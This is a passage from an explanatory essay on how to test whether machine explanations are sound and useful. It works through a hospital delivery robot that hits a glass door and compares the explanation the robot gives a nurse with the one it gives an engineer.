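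Tests of appropriate reliance look at what people do. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment that compared how often people correctly identified fake hotel reviews with and without a machine's explanations. At the hospital, an observer could record whether staff hold glass doors open for the robot, and should also record whether they let it pass beds and trolleys without hovering over it, since an explanation that made them nervous everywhere would have reduced their trust too much.

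This is closest to what the hospital cares about, but behaviour has other causes too. A nurse carrying two trays may understand the problem with glass but have no hand free for the door, so it is worth asking her what she expected as well as watching what she did.

Conversely, Zhou and Danks point out that people can learn from experience when to use a system without being able to put it into words. A porter who always reaches for the glass door but can't explain why would fail an interview despite acting correctly, which is the more important thing to test.

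| Test | What it asks of a nurse | How the slogan could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Say how good the explanation is | She hasn't seen a collision yet |
| Prediction | Say what the robot will do | The questions leave out glass, or accept "it will stop" |
| Spotting errors | Say which of its actions or reports are wrong | None of the errors involves glass |
| Reliance | Work alongside the robot | It meets no glass doors during the trial |

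None of these tests shows directly whether an explanation is true. A false explanation, such as "it can't see glass", can still lead people to do the right thing, so researchers need to check soundness against the machine itself. Nauta and colleagues describe a check in which researchers scramble the inside of a model and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't have depended much on how the model worked. Similarly, the trainer can ask whether she would have used the same slogan for any other delivery robot. If so, she probably didn't get it from studying this one.

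### One collision, two explanations

Suppose engineers have now programmed the robot to wait at every glass door on its map until someone opens it. Builders fit a new glass door in the west corridor, and nobody adds it to the map. The next day, a bed blocks the east corridor, so the robot goes west and hits the new door.

The robot could tell the nurse: "A bed was blocking my usual way, so I came down here. I hit the door because my laser often misses glass. Please hold it open for me."

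The robot could tell the engineer: "A bed blocked the east corridor at 14:02. I could wait or take the west corridor, which would take 40 seconds longer. I took the west corridor. My map showed no glass door there, so I didn't plan a wait. My scanner detected nothing ahead. The collision happened at 14:04."

| Criterion | Nurse's explanation | Engineer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | True | True |
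| Completeness | Leaves out the map, which she can't edit | Includes the map and the options, but not why the laser misses glass, which she knows |
| Contrast | Why it hit the door instead of stopping | Why it didn't wait, as it does at other glass doors |
| Familiar concepts | Beds, doors and a laser | Maps, routes and scanner readings |
| Limits | It often misses glass | It waits only at glass doors on its map |
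| Use | She can hold the door open | She can add the door to the map |

Both explanations describe a departure from the plan, as Langley and colleagues require, but only the engineer's explanation lists the alternatives. The nurse could ask for them.

If the robot swapped the two explanations, neither woman would hear anything false. But the engineer would learn only that the laser misses glass, and might order a new scanner when updating the map would be enough. The nurse would get an accurate log but wouldn't learn from it that she needs to hold the door.

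The hospital should test the two explanations differently. For the nurse, it could start with photographs of obstacles, much as Balali and colleagues did, then watch over the next few weeks whether she holds the new door open. Her rating of the explanation would be useful mainly for predicting whether she will listen to the next one.

The engineer could look at reports from several collisions, some caused by doors missing from the map and some by a faulty scanner, and try to find the cause of each. The hospital could also ask her what the robot would have done if the door had been on the map. She should answer that it would have waited.

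Once she has added the door, she will probably want to send the robot down the corridor again. If it stops, that won't prove much, because it had a 75% chance of stopping anyway. She needs to check its log to see whether it stopped because of the map.
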